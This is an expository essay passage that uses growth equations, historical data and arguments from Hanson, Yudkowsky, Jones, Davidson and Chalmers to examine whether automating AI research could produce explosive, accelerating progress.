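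Roodman takes the result of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that growth is less stable than standard theory suggests, not as a literal forecast. He illustrates this with an economy that can reinvest in all its inputs. One unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology as well makes it four. If the economy then adds four units to each input, it has six of each and produces 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this spiral by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, unaffected by output. For labour, that assumption is much more accurate after the demographic transition than before it.

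### Separate eras and doubtful data

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the history of world output as three eras of exponential growth rather than one continuous acceleration. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. The industrial era has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but output was doubling only about every 15 years, which Hanson thinks is because industry was still taking over from farming. In this account, growth speeds up only when one era replaces another. For instance, a new way of growing might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size.

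Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. But it has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if the theory behind it is wrong. When fitted to data up to 1900, Hanson's preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, while a simpler sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

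Growth could accelerate again even if it has come in separate eras. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that growth might stay slower than a continuous curve implies until a much faster era begins. In each of Hanson's eras, the economy grew over a hundred times faster than in the one before, and another jump of that size would mean it doubled about every two weeks. This estimate is closer to a guess than a forecast because it rests on only two past transitions.

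In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, which appear to come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating since the beginning of farming, and thinks the record fits a single transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as well.

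The studies of output are not independent checks on Kremer. For ancient times, economists estimate output largely by multiplying population by an income near subsistence. Roodman relies on the same source as Kremer for most of the early population figures. DeLong (1998), whose output estimates Hanson adapted, also puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million in the year 1. Roodman tested the effect of the older figures being all too high or all too low, and the median date moved by only three or four years. That test does not cover the case where some ancient figures are too high and others too low.

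The case that population growth accelerated before 1700 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's data only up to 1700, the result was compatible with plain exponential growth. Christiano replied that population grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and that growth at that rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That implies a world population of only about 13,000 when farming began, which is far too few. But if the population in the year 1 was larger, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which is quite possible. Christiano accepts that the estimate could be wrong by that much. He still favours continuous acceleration, partly because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better.

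Garfinkel also reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from recent data. For example, with λ at 1 and land's share at a third, β has to be below 3 for the loop to accelerate, and the economy-wide estimate from Bloom and colleagues is 3.1. However, the limit rises to 10 if land accounts for only a tenth of output, as Kremer considers in a version with capital.

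We therefore cannot determine from the ancient record whether the loop accelerated for ten thousand years or only for a few centuries. The evidence that it later broke is much better, because it comes from modern birth rates and incomes. Machines could restore the loop if output could buy more of them and they could do the research that people do now. We cannot infer from population history whether they will, because each additional person already had a human mind.

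## What changes when machines supply the research labour

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people have only ever improved their knowledge and tools, while the brain that does the improving has stayed the same. He expected an AI that could rewrite its own code to break with all earlier progress, because it would change the improver as well. Hanson pointed out in *Engelbart as UberTool?* (2008) that Engelbart's laboratory had already tried bootstrapping and never came close to runaway growth. The two argued about it for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias.

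### Yudkowsky's distinction and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky drew the distinction from biology. Natural selection produced cats, which do not change how it works. Sexual reproduction was a rare exception because it changed how genes combine in each generation, and so changed how selection works. Science comes closest to such an exception in human history because it teaches people how to test their ideas, but it does not change their brains. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rebuild their own mind to follow it.

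An AI might be able to use its research to improve itself. If someone asked a human programmer for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it would be an ordinary job. But an AI that relies on such an algorithm itself could install the better version and start its next job with a better memory. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a series of drugs that each add five points to people's IQ. He found it plausible that such drugs would shorten the economy's doubling time only to about seven years, because they would change the brain only slightly.

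A program that can rewrite itself may still stop improving, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that worked with rules of thumb and could change them, including its rules for changing other rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules.

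In Hanson's account, Engelbart's team failed in a similar way. Its tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools, and the team dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them.

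Hanson's broader objection was that such feedback is common in economies. Many innovations let people improve something they previously had to take as given, and each makes it easier to improve other things. Hanson questioned why only changes to the architecture of a mind should count as recursive. Dozens of factors usually grow together and speed one another up, yet the total grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two factors that speed each other up and ignores everything else, including diminishing returns, can derive infinite growth. A real explosion would need a feedback loop much stronger than the effects that damp it.

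Hanson also argued that if changes to the improver matter most, the largest jumps in growth in history should have come with them. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the argument, and that farming mattered because it supported a hundred times as many people. In that case, more minds can speed up progress without any change to the minds, as in Kremer's population loop.

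Yudkowsky suggested, in discussing Engelbart, that a computer might make someone 10 per cent better at various kinds of work, but that people still had to do the rest because a mouse does not design better mice on its own. Hanson thought 10 per cent was implausibly low, even for making computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the only gains that matter here are those that go into tools for making better tools, and that most office work contributes none.

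Hanson's objection holds against any argument that infers an explosion from the existence of a feedback loop alone. But the modern growth he describes occurred in economies where people did the research and better technology did not produce more people, so we cannot infer from it how strong the loop becomes when machines do the research.

### Machine labour in Jones's equation

Jones's equation includes the diminishing returns that Hanson found missing:

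dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

While people do the research, a rise in the technology, A, leaves the number of researchers, L, where it was. Now suppose that AI systems can do all the research, each as well as a human researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how recent models represent this. Let C be the computing power devoted to the research, and let A be the efficiency of the AI software, here meaning how much research work each unit of computing power can do. The amount of labour is then

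L = C × A

A company whose computers can run 10,000 AI researchers might find a way to run each on half the computing power. It could then run 20,000 without buying a chip or hiring anyone. If people still had to do part of the work, total research labour would not double.

Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, everything in front of the last term is constant, so this is the growth equation with

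p = 1 + λ − β

For a fixed group of human researchers, p was 1 − β, so full automation adds λ to the feedback exponent. Growth accelerates by itself if p is above 1, which requires λ > β.

This condition compares the labour the loop supplies with the labour it needs. Each time A doubles, the same computers supply twice as much research labour. But further improvements are now harder to find, so keeping the growth rate steady takes 2^(β/λ) times as much labour as before. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, that is 1.74 times as much, so doubling the labour is more than enough and growth speeds up. If β is 1.2 instead, it is 2.30 times as much, and growth slows down.

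The condition for accelerating growth is usually stated as r > 1, where r, the returns to research, is λ divided by β. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe r as the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. They count cumulative effort because today's technology builds on all the work so far. By this measure, 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100.

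Davidson and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of the output, or 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. Once the inputs have doubled to 400, the system has to reinvest 4 units to keep growing at 1 per cent, which requires an output of 40. If it produces 50, it reinvests 5, and growth rises to 1.25 per cent. The input has to be something that reinvestment can increase, as labour was before the demographic transition. In early 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote, people still did almost all the thinking behind AI improvements, so the feedback loop was weak.

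The steady-growth formula from human research leads to the same threshold. In that formula, technology grows r times as fast as the number of researchers. When machines do the research on a fixed amount of computing power, the number of researchers grows as fast as the technology. The technology would then have to grow r times as fast as itself, which is possible only if r is exactly 1. With any other value, growth keeps speeding up or slowing down.

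The AI researchers could do all this without rewriting their own code, by building a separate successor or improving the software that runs them, provided that the gains let the company do more research on the same computers. In the equation, the key step is that better technology increases the supply of labour. Self-rewriting is one way to achieve this, which is the main reason Yudkowsky's distinction is useful.

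Kremer's population loop has the same structure, except that a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually brought 3 per cent more people. In the AI model, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency brings only 1 per cent more researchers, so λ has to exceed β, whereas Kremer's loop only needed 3λ to exceed β. We cannot compare the two values of β directly, because they describe different technologies. But the AI loop gets less labour from each gain, so any advantage it has must come from something else. A more obvious advantage is speed, since a company can put better software to work much sooner than a family can raise a child.

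Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which growth accelerates if the strengths of two feedback loops add up to more than 1. In the first loop, the level of technology makes further improvement easier or harder, whoever does the research. Its strength is 1 − β in Jones's equation. In the second, called the core loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two steps.

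When L equals C × A, the elasticity of research labour with respect to efficiency is 1, and the core loop has strength λ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, the strengths of the two loops add up to 1.2. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency added only 0.7 per cent to the research labour that AI could supply, the total would be 0.9, and growth would slow even with AI doing all the research.

### Two cases

Suppose that λ is 1, computing power stays fixed, and software efficiency takes 12 months to double for the first time. The table compares AI researchers with a fixed human team that starts at the same pace.

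| | Human team, β = 0.8 | AI researchers, β = 0.8 | Human team, β = 1.2 | AI researchers, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback exponent (p) | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 74% longer | 13% shorter | 130% longer | 15% longer |
| Efficiency after seven years (start = 1) | 9.8 | 137,000 | 6.9 | 35 |
| Time to double ten times | 344 years | 5.8 years | about 3,200 years | 20 years |

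With AI researchers and β at 0.8, the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the third 9.1. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in about 70 months and another thousandfold in the next 17, so the million-fold gain comes after about 87 months. The model reaches its singularity after about 93 months.

With β at 1.2, the second doubling takes 13.8 months and the third 15.8, and a million-fold gain takes about a century. But the two cases are hard to tell apart at the start. After two years, efficiency has risen 4.5-fold in the accelerating case and 3.7-fold in the slowing one, a gap that a modest measurement error could hide.

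With full automation, better technology brings more research labour, a link that human-driven progress lacked. This makes a large difference in both cases, but it does not guarantee acceleration. With the β of 0.2 estimated for chips, p would be 1.8 if AI did the research. With the β of 3.1 estimated for the American economy, p would be −1.1, and each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before. Neither figure describes AI software, for which Davidson and colleagues put r at around 1, possibly slightly higher. That is too close to the threshold to rule out either case in the table.

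A loop below the threshold can still magnify growth that comes from outside it. If computing power grows steadily, research labour grows both because there are more computers and because each one does more work. With λ at 1 and β at 1.2, the growth rate of efficiency settles at five times that of computing power, so 10 per cent more computing power a year would eventually sustain 50 per cent growth in efficiency. A human workforce growing at 10 per cent a year would sustain only about 8 per cent. But the faster growth would fade if the company stopped adding computers, so the acceleration would not be self-sustaining.

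Automation may also cause a sudden increase in speed, separate from any later acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that shortly after AI can do all of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This would raise the pace of progress whatever the value of r. If it made research ten times as fast in the case where β is 1.2, efficiency would first double in about five weeks and would rise a thousandfold in two years. People living through this might reasonably call it an explosion, even though each doubling would still take longer than the last.

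The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. In the accelerating case, r is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25. It would also be 1.25 if λ were 0.5 and β were 0.4, meaning that the AI researchers duplicated more of one another's work but the difficulty of finding improvements rose more slowly. Each doubling would then take only 7 per cent less time than the last, and the singularity would come after about 179 months instead of 93. Because only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from a record of steady growth, even a precise estimate of r would leave the timing very uncertain.

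Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, which could happen well before twenty doublings. Suppose that β starts at 0.8 and rises to 1.2 once efficiency has increased a thousandfold, with no sudden drop in the growth rate at that point. The next thousandfold gain would then take about 70 months, as long as the first, instead of the 17 months it would take if β stayed at 0.8. This loop would accelerate for almost six years and produce a million-fold gain in under twelve, without approaching a singularity.

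Such a large gain also requires enough improvements to exist. In 2008, Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which doubled an AI's effectiveness and so gave it just enough extra ability to find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by about a million. Hanson asked what evidence there was for such a dense series, since he had seen mostly variations on a few recycled ideas in AI research. Many small improvements could also add up to each doubling, but there would have to be enough of them. The equation assumes that there are always more improvements to find, and that the effort needed to find them rises smoothly.

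### An explosion of labour

In this model, AI researchers are as good as human researchers and do not improve. Progress only lets the same computers run more of them. After a million-fold gain in efficiency, a company that began with the equivalent of 10,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 10 billion. Ord therefore says the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

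This makes acceleration easier in one respect than in Good's argument, which relied on an ultraintelligent machine. Machines that only match human researchers are enough if they can do all the work and r is above 1. A company could reach this point while its AI systems were still worse than people at many tasks unrelated to AI research.

Counting researchers also ignores differences in their intelligence. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models treated AI systems as "little black boxes" that resembled people but were cheaper and more numerous. He argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Jones's equation can allow for this by setting λ below 1. But Yudkowsky also pointed out that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's. Similarly, a more intelligent researcher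 might make discoveries that no number of less intelligent ones could, and the equation has no term for that difference.

Ord considers the model something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine this with gains in efficiency. However, this holds only if the model's other assumptions are right. One is that extra researchers remain useful on a fixed amount of computing power, even though they need some of that power to run their experiments. Eth and Davidson count the shortage of computing power for experiments among the major obstacles to a software-driven explosion, along with the months it can take to train each new system. If either obstacle is serious enough, progress could be slower than the model predicts, even if the researchers become more intelligent.

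## Research that is only partly automated

The threshold of r > 1 applies when AI systems do all the research. In practice, companies will hand over some tasks before others, perhaps coding early and the choice of research questions late. While automation is partial, the gain to the core loop depends on whether extra work on the automated tasks can make up for too little work on the rest.

### When every task is necessary

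Suppose a research result takes 100 hours of human work, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 of those hours. If the AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, the result takes 19 hours and research goes 5.3 times as fast. If the AI is a hundred times as fast, research goes 9.2 times as fast. Even if its part takes no time, ten hours of human work remain, so research can go at most ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued for computers that run only part of a program in parallel. If AI takes over a share f of the work, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − f).

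The same limit weakens the feedback. Once the AI's part takes almost no time, a more efficient AI adds almost nothing to research. In Jones's equation, research labour becomes H/(1 − f), where H is the number of human researchers. This does not rise with the technology, A, so the feedback exponent is 1 − β, as it was for a human team.

In the earlier case, β is 0.8, λ is 1 and a human team needs 12 months for the first doubling of software efficiency. A tenfold speed-up from AI cuts that to about five weeks, but each doubling still takes 74 per cent longer than the one before. After about 15 months, efficiency has risen 18-fold and the growth rate has fallen back to what it was before the company used AI. From then on, the company can raise the growth rate only by hiring more people or automating more of their work.

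### When machines can stand in for people

Economists often use a more forgiving formula called the Cobb-Douglas form. It raises each input to a power and multiplies the results together, with powers that add up to 1. If machine labour is C × A, as before, total research labour is

L = H^(1 − f) × (C × A)^f

where f again stands for the share of tasks that machines do. In this formula, 1 per cent more machine labour always adds f per cent to total research labour, however abundant machine labour already is. With f at 0.9, a thousandfold increase in machine labour multiplies research labour by about 500, whereas Amdahl's law would never allow more than ten.

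Substituting this L into Jones's equation, with H and C fixed, gives a feedback exponent of

p = 1 + fλ − β

Growth accelerates by itself when p is above 1, which requires

f > β/λ

Since β/λ is 1/r, the threshold is 80 per cent automation if r is 1.25 and 20 per cent if r is 5, the value Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips. If r is below 1, even full automation is not enough. The table uses β = 0.8 and λ = 1.

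| Share of research automated | Cobb-Douglas: each doubling, compared with the one before | Every task necessary: largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% longer | none |
| 50% | 23% longer | 2 times |
| 80% | the same | 5 times |
| 90% | 7% shorter | 10 times |
| 99% | 12% shorter | 100 times |
| 100% | 13% shorter | no limit |

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that AI can easily substitute for human researchers. With f at 0.9, a company could dismiss nine in ten of its human researchers and make up the loss with 29 per cent more machine labour. That is hard to believe if those researchers were doing work the AI could not do. But Amdahl's law is probably too strict, because a laboratory with too few people to review its experiments could have AI systems screen the proposals more carefully, so that each hour of human review achieves more.

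### Automating the production of ideas

The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The elasticity is zero when every task is needed in fixed proportions, and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas form.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this scale to the tasks that go into producing ideas. The research equation used above is Charles Jones's. They first considered a single burst of automation, after which people keep the remaining tasks permanently. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of human researchers eventually limits the output of ideas. The burst then raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, provided that ideas get harder to find. If the elasticity is exactly 1, long-run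 growth rises because machines have become permanently more important and the economy can keep adding them.

With an elasticity above 1, people are no longer a necessary input, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions even if automation goes no further. Ordinary investment in laboratory equipment would be enough to cause the explosion. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case.

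If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Each time the remaining tasks halve, the labour available for each one doubles, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. A constant staff therefore has the effect of a growing one. If every task is necessary, automating 7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year does about as much for research as hiring 7 per cent more people each year, as the chip industry did to sustain its 35 per cent growth.

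The result is steady exponential growth rather than acceleration, which may be why a long history of automating research has not led to explosive growth. Economists no longer type drafts on typewriters or fetch articles from library shelves, and biologists have machines that sequence genomes. Each change let researchers spend more time on the tasks that remained.

In the Cobb-Douglas form, by contrast, a singularity can occur while people still do many of the tasks. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in research and half in the production of goods, and β is 0.5. Income becomes infinite in finite time if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent. The machines are equipment that the economy buys with its output, so investment is also part of the feedback.

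Partial automation could even slow innovation. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which each innovation needs a step that machines can do, followed by a step that needs human researchers. A company earns profits from an innovation only until a rival replaces it. If AI makes the machine step very fast, the replacement arrives sooner, so companies have less reason to pay for the human step. In the extreme case, they stop paying for it and growth tapers off. This argument depends on how companies earn back their spending, so it applies less where governments or very patient investors fund the research.

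### Weak links

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones explains in an earlier version of the essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that this is because computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks weak links and argues that economic growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

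*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the term a precise meaning. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task has infinite output. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. This supports a value below 1 for the economy, but it does not establish the value for AI research.

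Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much the elasticity matters. He starts with a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and two thirds on people, roughly as American research does. He then assumes that the machines become infinitely productive and take over some of the tasks that people do now. His main example uses an elasticity of 0.5. The last column applies the same formula to the case where every task is strictly necessary.

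| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up, elasticity 0.5 | Largest speed-up, every task necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

The last figure is 15 rather than the 10 that Amdahl's law gives, because making the machines infinitely productive also frees up the third of the budget that the laboratory used to spend on them. Both elasticities are below 1, so people limit research in both columns, but the gap between 15 and 225 shows how little we can conclude from the automated share alone.

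To speed up research tenfold with an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks even if it were infinitely productive. If it takes over 60 per cent, it has to become a hundred times as productive, and at 80 per cent, ten times. A broader range of abilities can therefore be worth more than extreme ability at a few tasks.

Some research machines, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, may not improve with better AI. If AI does only half of what machines now do in research, making it infinitely productive speeds up research by 44 per cent, compared with 125 per cent if all the machines improve that much. Benjamin Jones therefore expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics. This favours the core loop, because AI research is mostly software, although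 it also needs computing power for experiments.

Even full automation can leave a bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power stations became only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. If an essential task runs into a physical limit, it will hold back everything else, whether people or machines perform it.

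### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Amdahl's law and Benjamin Jones's upper limits both assume that people keep a fixed share of the tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Their general condition for explosive growth is that the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

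Jones's equation gives an idea of how fast is fast enough. If every task is necessary, research labour is H/(1 − f), so it rises as the human share, 1 − f, shrinks. Suppose that better AI takes over more tasks, so that the human share falls in proportion to A^(−a). Research labour then rises in proportion to A^a, and the feedback exponent is

p = 1 + aλ − β

This is the Cobb-Douglas result with a in place of f. Growth accelerates by itself if a is greater than β/λ and the company has enough machine labour for all the tasks it has automated. People can stay in research throughout, but their share of it has to keep shrinking.

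That condition is demanding. With β at 0.8 and λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency has to cut the human share of the work by more than 43 per cent. If people initially do 10 per cent of the work, they must do less than 5.7 per cent after one doubling, less than 3.3 per cent after two, and less than 0.04 per cent after a thousandfold gain. In practice, the human share may not shrink so smoothly. If people always have to do one indispensable task that made up 1 per cent of the original work, research can never go more than a hundred times as fast as it did before automation.

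AI could also become able to do more tasks than the available computers can handle. Trammell and Korinek describe this case for the whole economy. Machines are then the scarce input, and people go back to working on tasks that machines could do. An extra machine can do the work of extra people, so human labor is no longer a bottleneck.

Historical evidence suggests that automating new tasks matters more than improving the machines that do already automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but their machines had kept improving, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and the estimate is rough because it relies on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies automated and when.

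In their model of the future, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, and growth accelerates for at least fifty years. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, however, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives to the importance economists give such bottlenecks.

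Both models allow a singularity, so the disagreement is mainly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on past machines, most of which did a narrow range of tasks. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent AI progress and get a singularity within years, but they assume from the start that AI does all software research. One new AI model can take over many tasks at once, so the historical pace looks too slow for AI research. But the tasks that remain longest are likely to be the hardest for AI, and recent progress on easier tasks may be a poor guide to progress on those.

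### Growth spurts

Even when AI does all the research, it may be much better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI helps to improve. Because efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed, and the computing costs of the two algorithms add up,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is the efficiency of the whole system, A₁ is the efficiency of the algorithm that stays the same, and A₂ is the efficiency of the one that AI improves.

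Suppose the system needs 100 units of computing power, 10 for the fixed algorithm and 90 for the other. AI does all the research on the larger part, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5. If that part were the whole system, p would be 1.5 and growth would head for a singularity. With the fixed algorithm included, growth speeds up only until the larger part needs 30 units. The system then needs 40 units, so it is 2.5 times as efficient as at the start, and its growth rate has risen by about a fifth. By the time efficiency has risen fivefold, growth is slower than at the start. At nine times the original efficiency, growth has fallen to about a tenth of its initial rate, and efficiency never reaches ten times its original level.

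Amdahl's law applies here too, but to the AI system's computing cost instead of the researchers' hours. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. During the spurt, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds, so someone could measure it correctly then and still be wrong about what comes next.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its best possible performance. If the code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, for example, research can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a great deal.

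Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute. A program can quickly test whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but testing a new model architecture takes much more time and compute. Early gains may therefore come disproportionately from work like speeding up finished models. If AI systems later become good at designing architectures too, the part of the research cost that had stayed fixed will start to fall, and growth could speed up again.

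## Whether more intelligent machines are proportionally better researchers

The labour models count AI researchers without allowing for differences in their intelligence. They therefore leave out how much a 10 per cent increase in a machine's intelligence, for example, would improve the successor it can design. We need to know this to tell whether a feedback loop that runs through intelligence accelerates.

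### Chalmers's argument

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's short passage into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

- *Equivalence: there will be AI, probably within centuries.* Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The brain also appears to be a machine, which a computer could imitate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
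- *Extension: AI+ will follow within decades.* People can improve almost any program after they first write it. If they produce AI by machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.
- *Amplification: AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.* Each machine can design a better one than its own designer could, and enough such steps lead to AI++.

All three premises assume that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that they choose not to use them.

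The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. The 49th machine is then over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

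Small departures from proportionality make a large difference. In every case in the table, the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers. The cases differ in how much a designer's extra intelligence improves the design.

| Gain in the design from a 1% more intelligent designer | Improvement made by the tenth generation | Intelligence after 20 generations (humans = 1) | Eventual limit |
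|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.9% | 3.8% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.7 | none |
| 1.1% | 25% | 235 | none |

The first row is close to Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, in which a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of AI system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

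Even if the thesis holds exactly, growth is merely exponential if every generation takes the same time. Chalmers gets a singularity by also assuming that each machine runs twice as fast as the last, so each generation takes half as long.

The thesis that more intelligent machines are proportionally better researchers depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as other claims about the shape of growth depend on their scales. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are a poor guide to machines far more intelligent than we are. For the feedback loop, the useful measure is how much research a machine can do.

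Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. His main example is Alan Turing, who he says was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still much worse at designing computers. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains stay proportional over many generations.

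Chalmers could avoid the first objection by replacing intelligence with any ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming. But as Thorstad points out, it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design machines at all. The example therefore gives the thesis almost no support, although that does not make the thesis false.

### Evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked to the evolution of the human brain for evidence of how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much extra thinking a machine gains by using its present thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms. Yudkowsky illustrates these returns with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942 by slowly pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. At first, the number of neutrons rose after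 each pull and then levelled off. Once each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, the number kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

AI would stay below this threshold if each further step in performance took exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution counts against that. If brains had become much harder to improve, later steps should have taken much longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the next step, to modern humans, took about 1.8 million.

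The growth of the human brain also suggests that extra thinking did not bring sharply diminishing benefits. If it had, a more efficient brain could have shrunk, freeing some of the roughly one-fifth of the body's energy that the brain uses. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. A fourfold increase is also far less than the exponential growth in hardware that some sceptics think every gain in intelligence requires.

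Perhaps improvements did get harder to find, but competition between people increasingly rewarded intelligence, which made up for it. Yudkowsky replies that this could not have hidden a steep decline, because evolution would have mostly stopped if the benefits had become very small. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the population, and for a 0.01 per cent rise the chance is about 0.02 per cent. He allows an exception if people strongly preferred the most intelligent mates, since tiny gains in intelligence could then have brought large reproductive rewards.

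Natural selection, however, did not become more intelligent as brains improved, so the fossil record can show only how hard brains were to improve for a process of constant ability. Yudkowsky argues that progress would speed up if the minds being improved did the improving. In the growth equation, linear progress under constant effort means that p is 0. If effort instead rises in proportion to intelligence, p becomes 1, which gives exponential growth but no explosion.

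Yudkowsky describes the evolutionary record as linear or moderately faster than linear, but thinks growing selection for intelligence could explain any growth beyond linear. This evidence therefore puts the feedback loop near the threshold, not clearly above it, unless greater intelligence improves research more than proportionally. Engineers can also plan ahead, which is why they can easily make wheels and evolution almost never does. Planning ahead should make progress faster, but it does not show that progress would accelerate.

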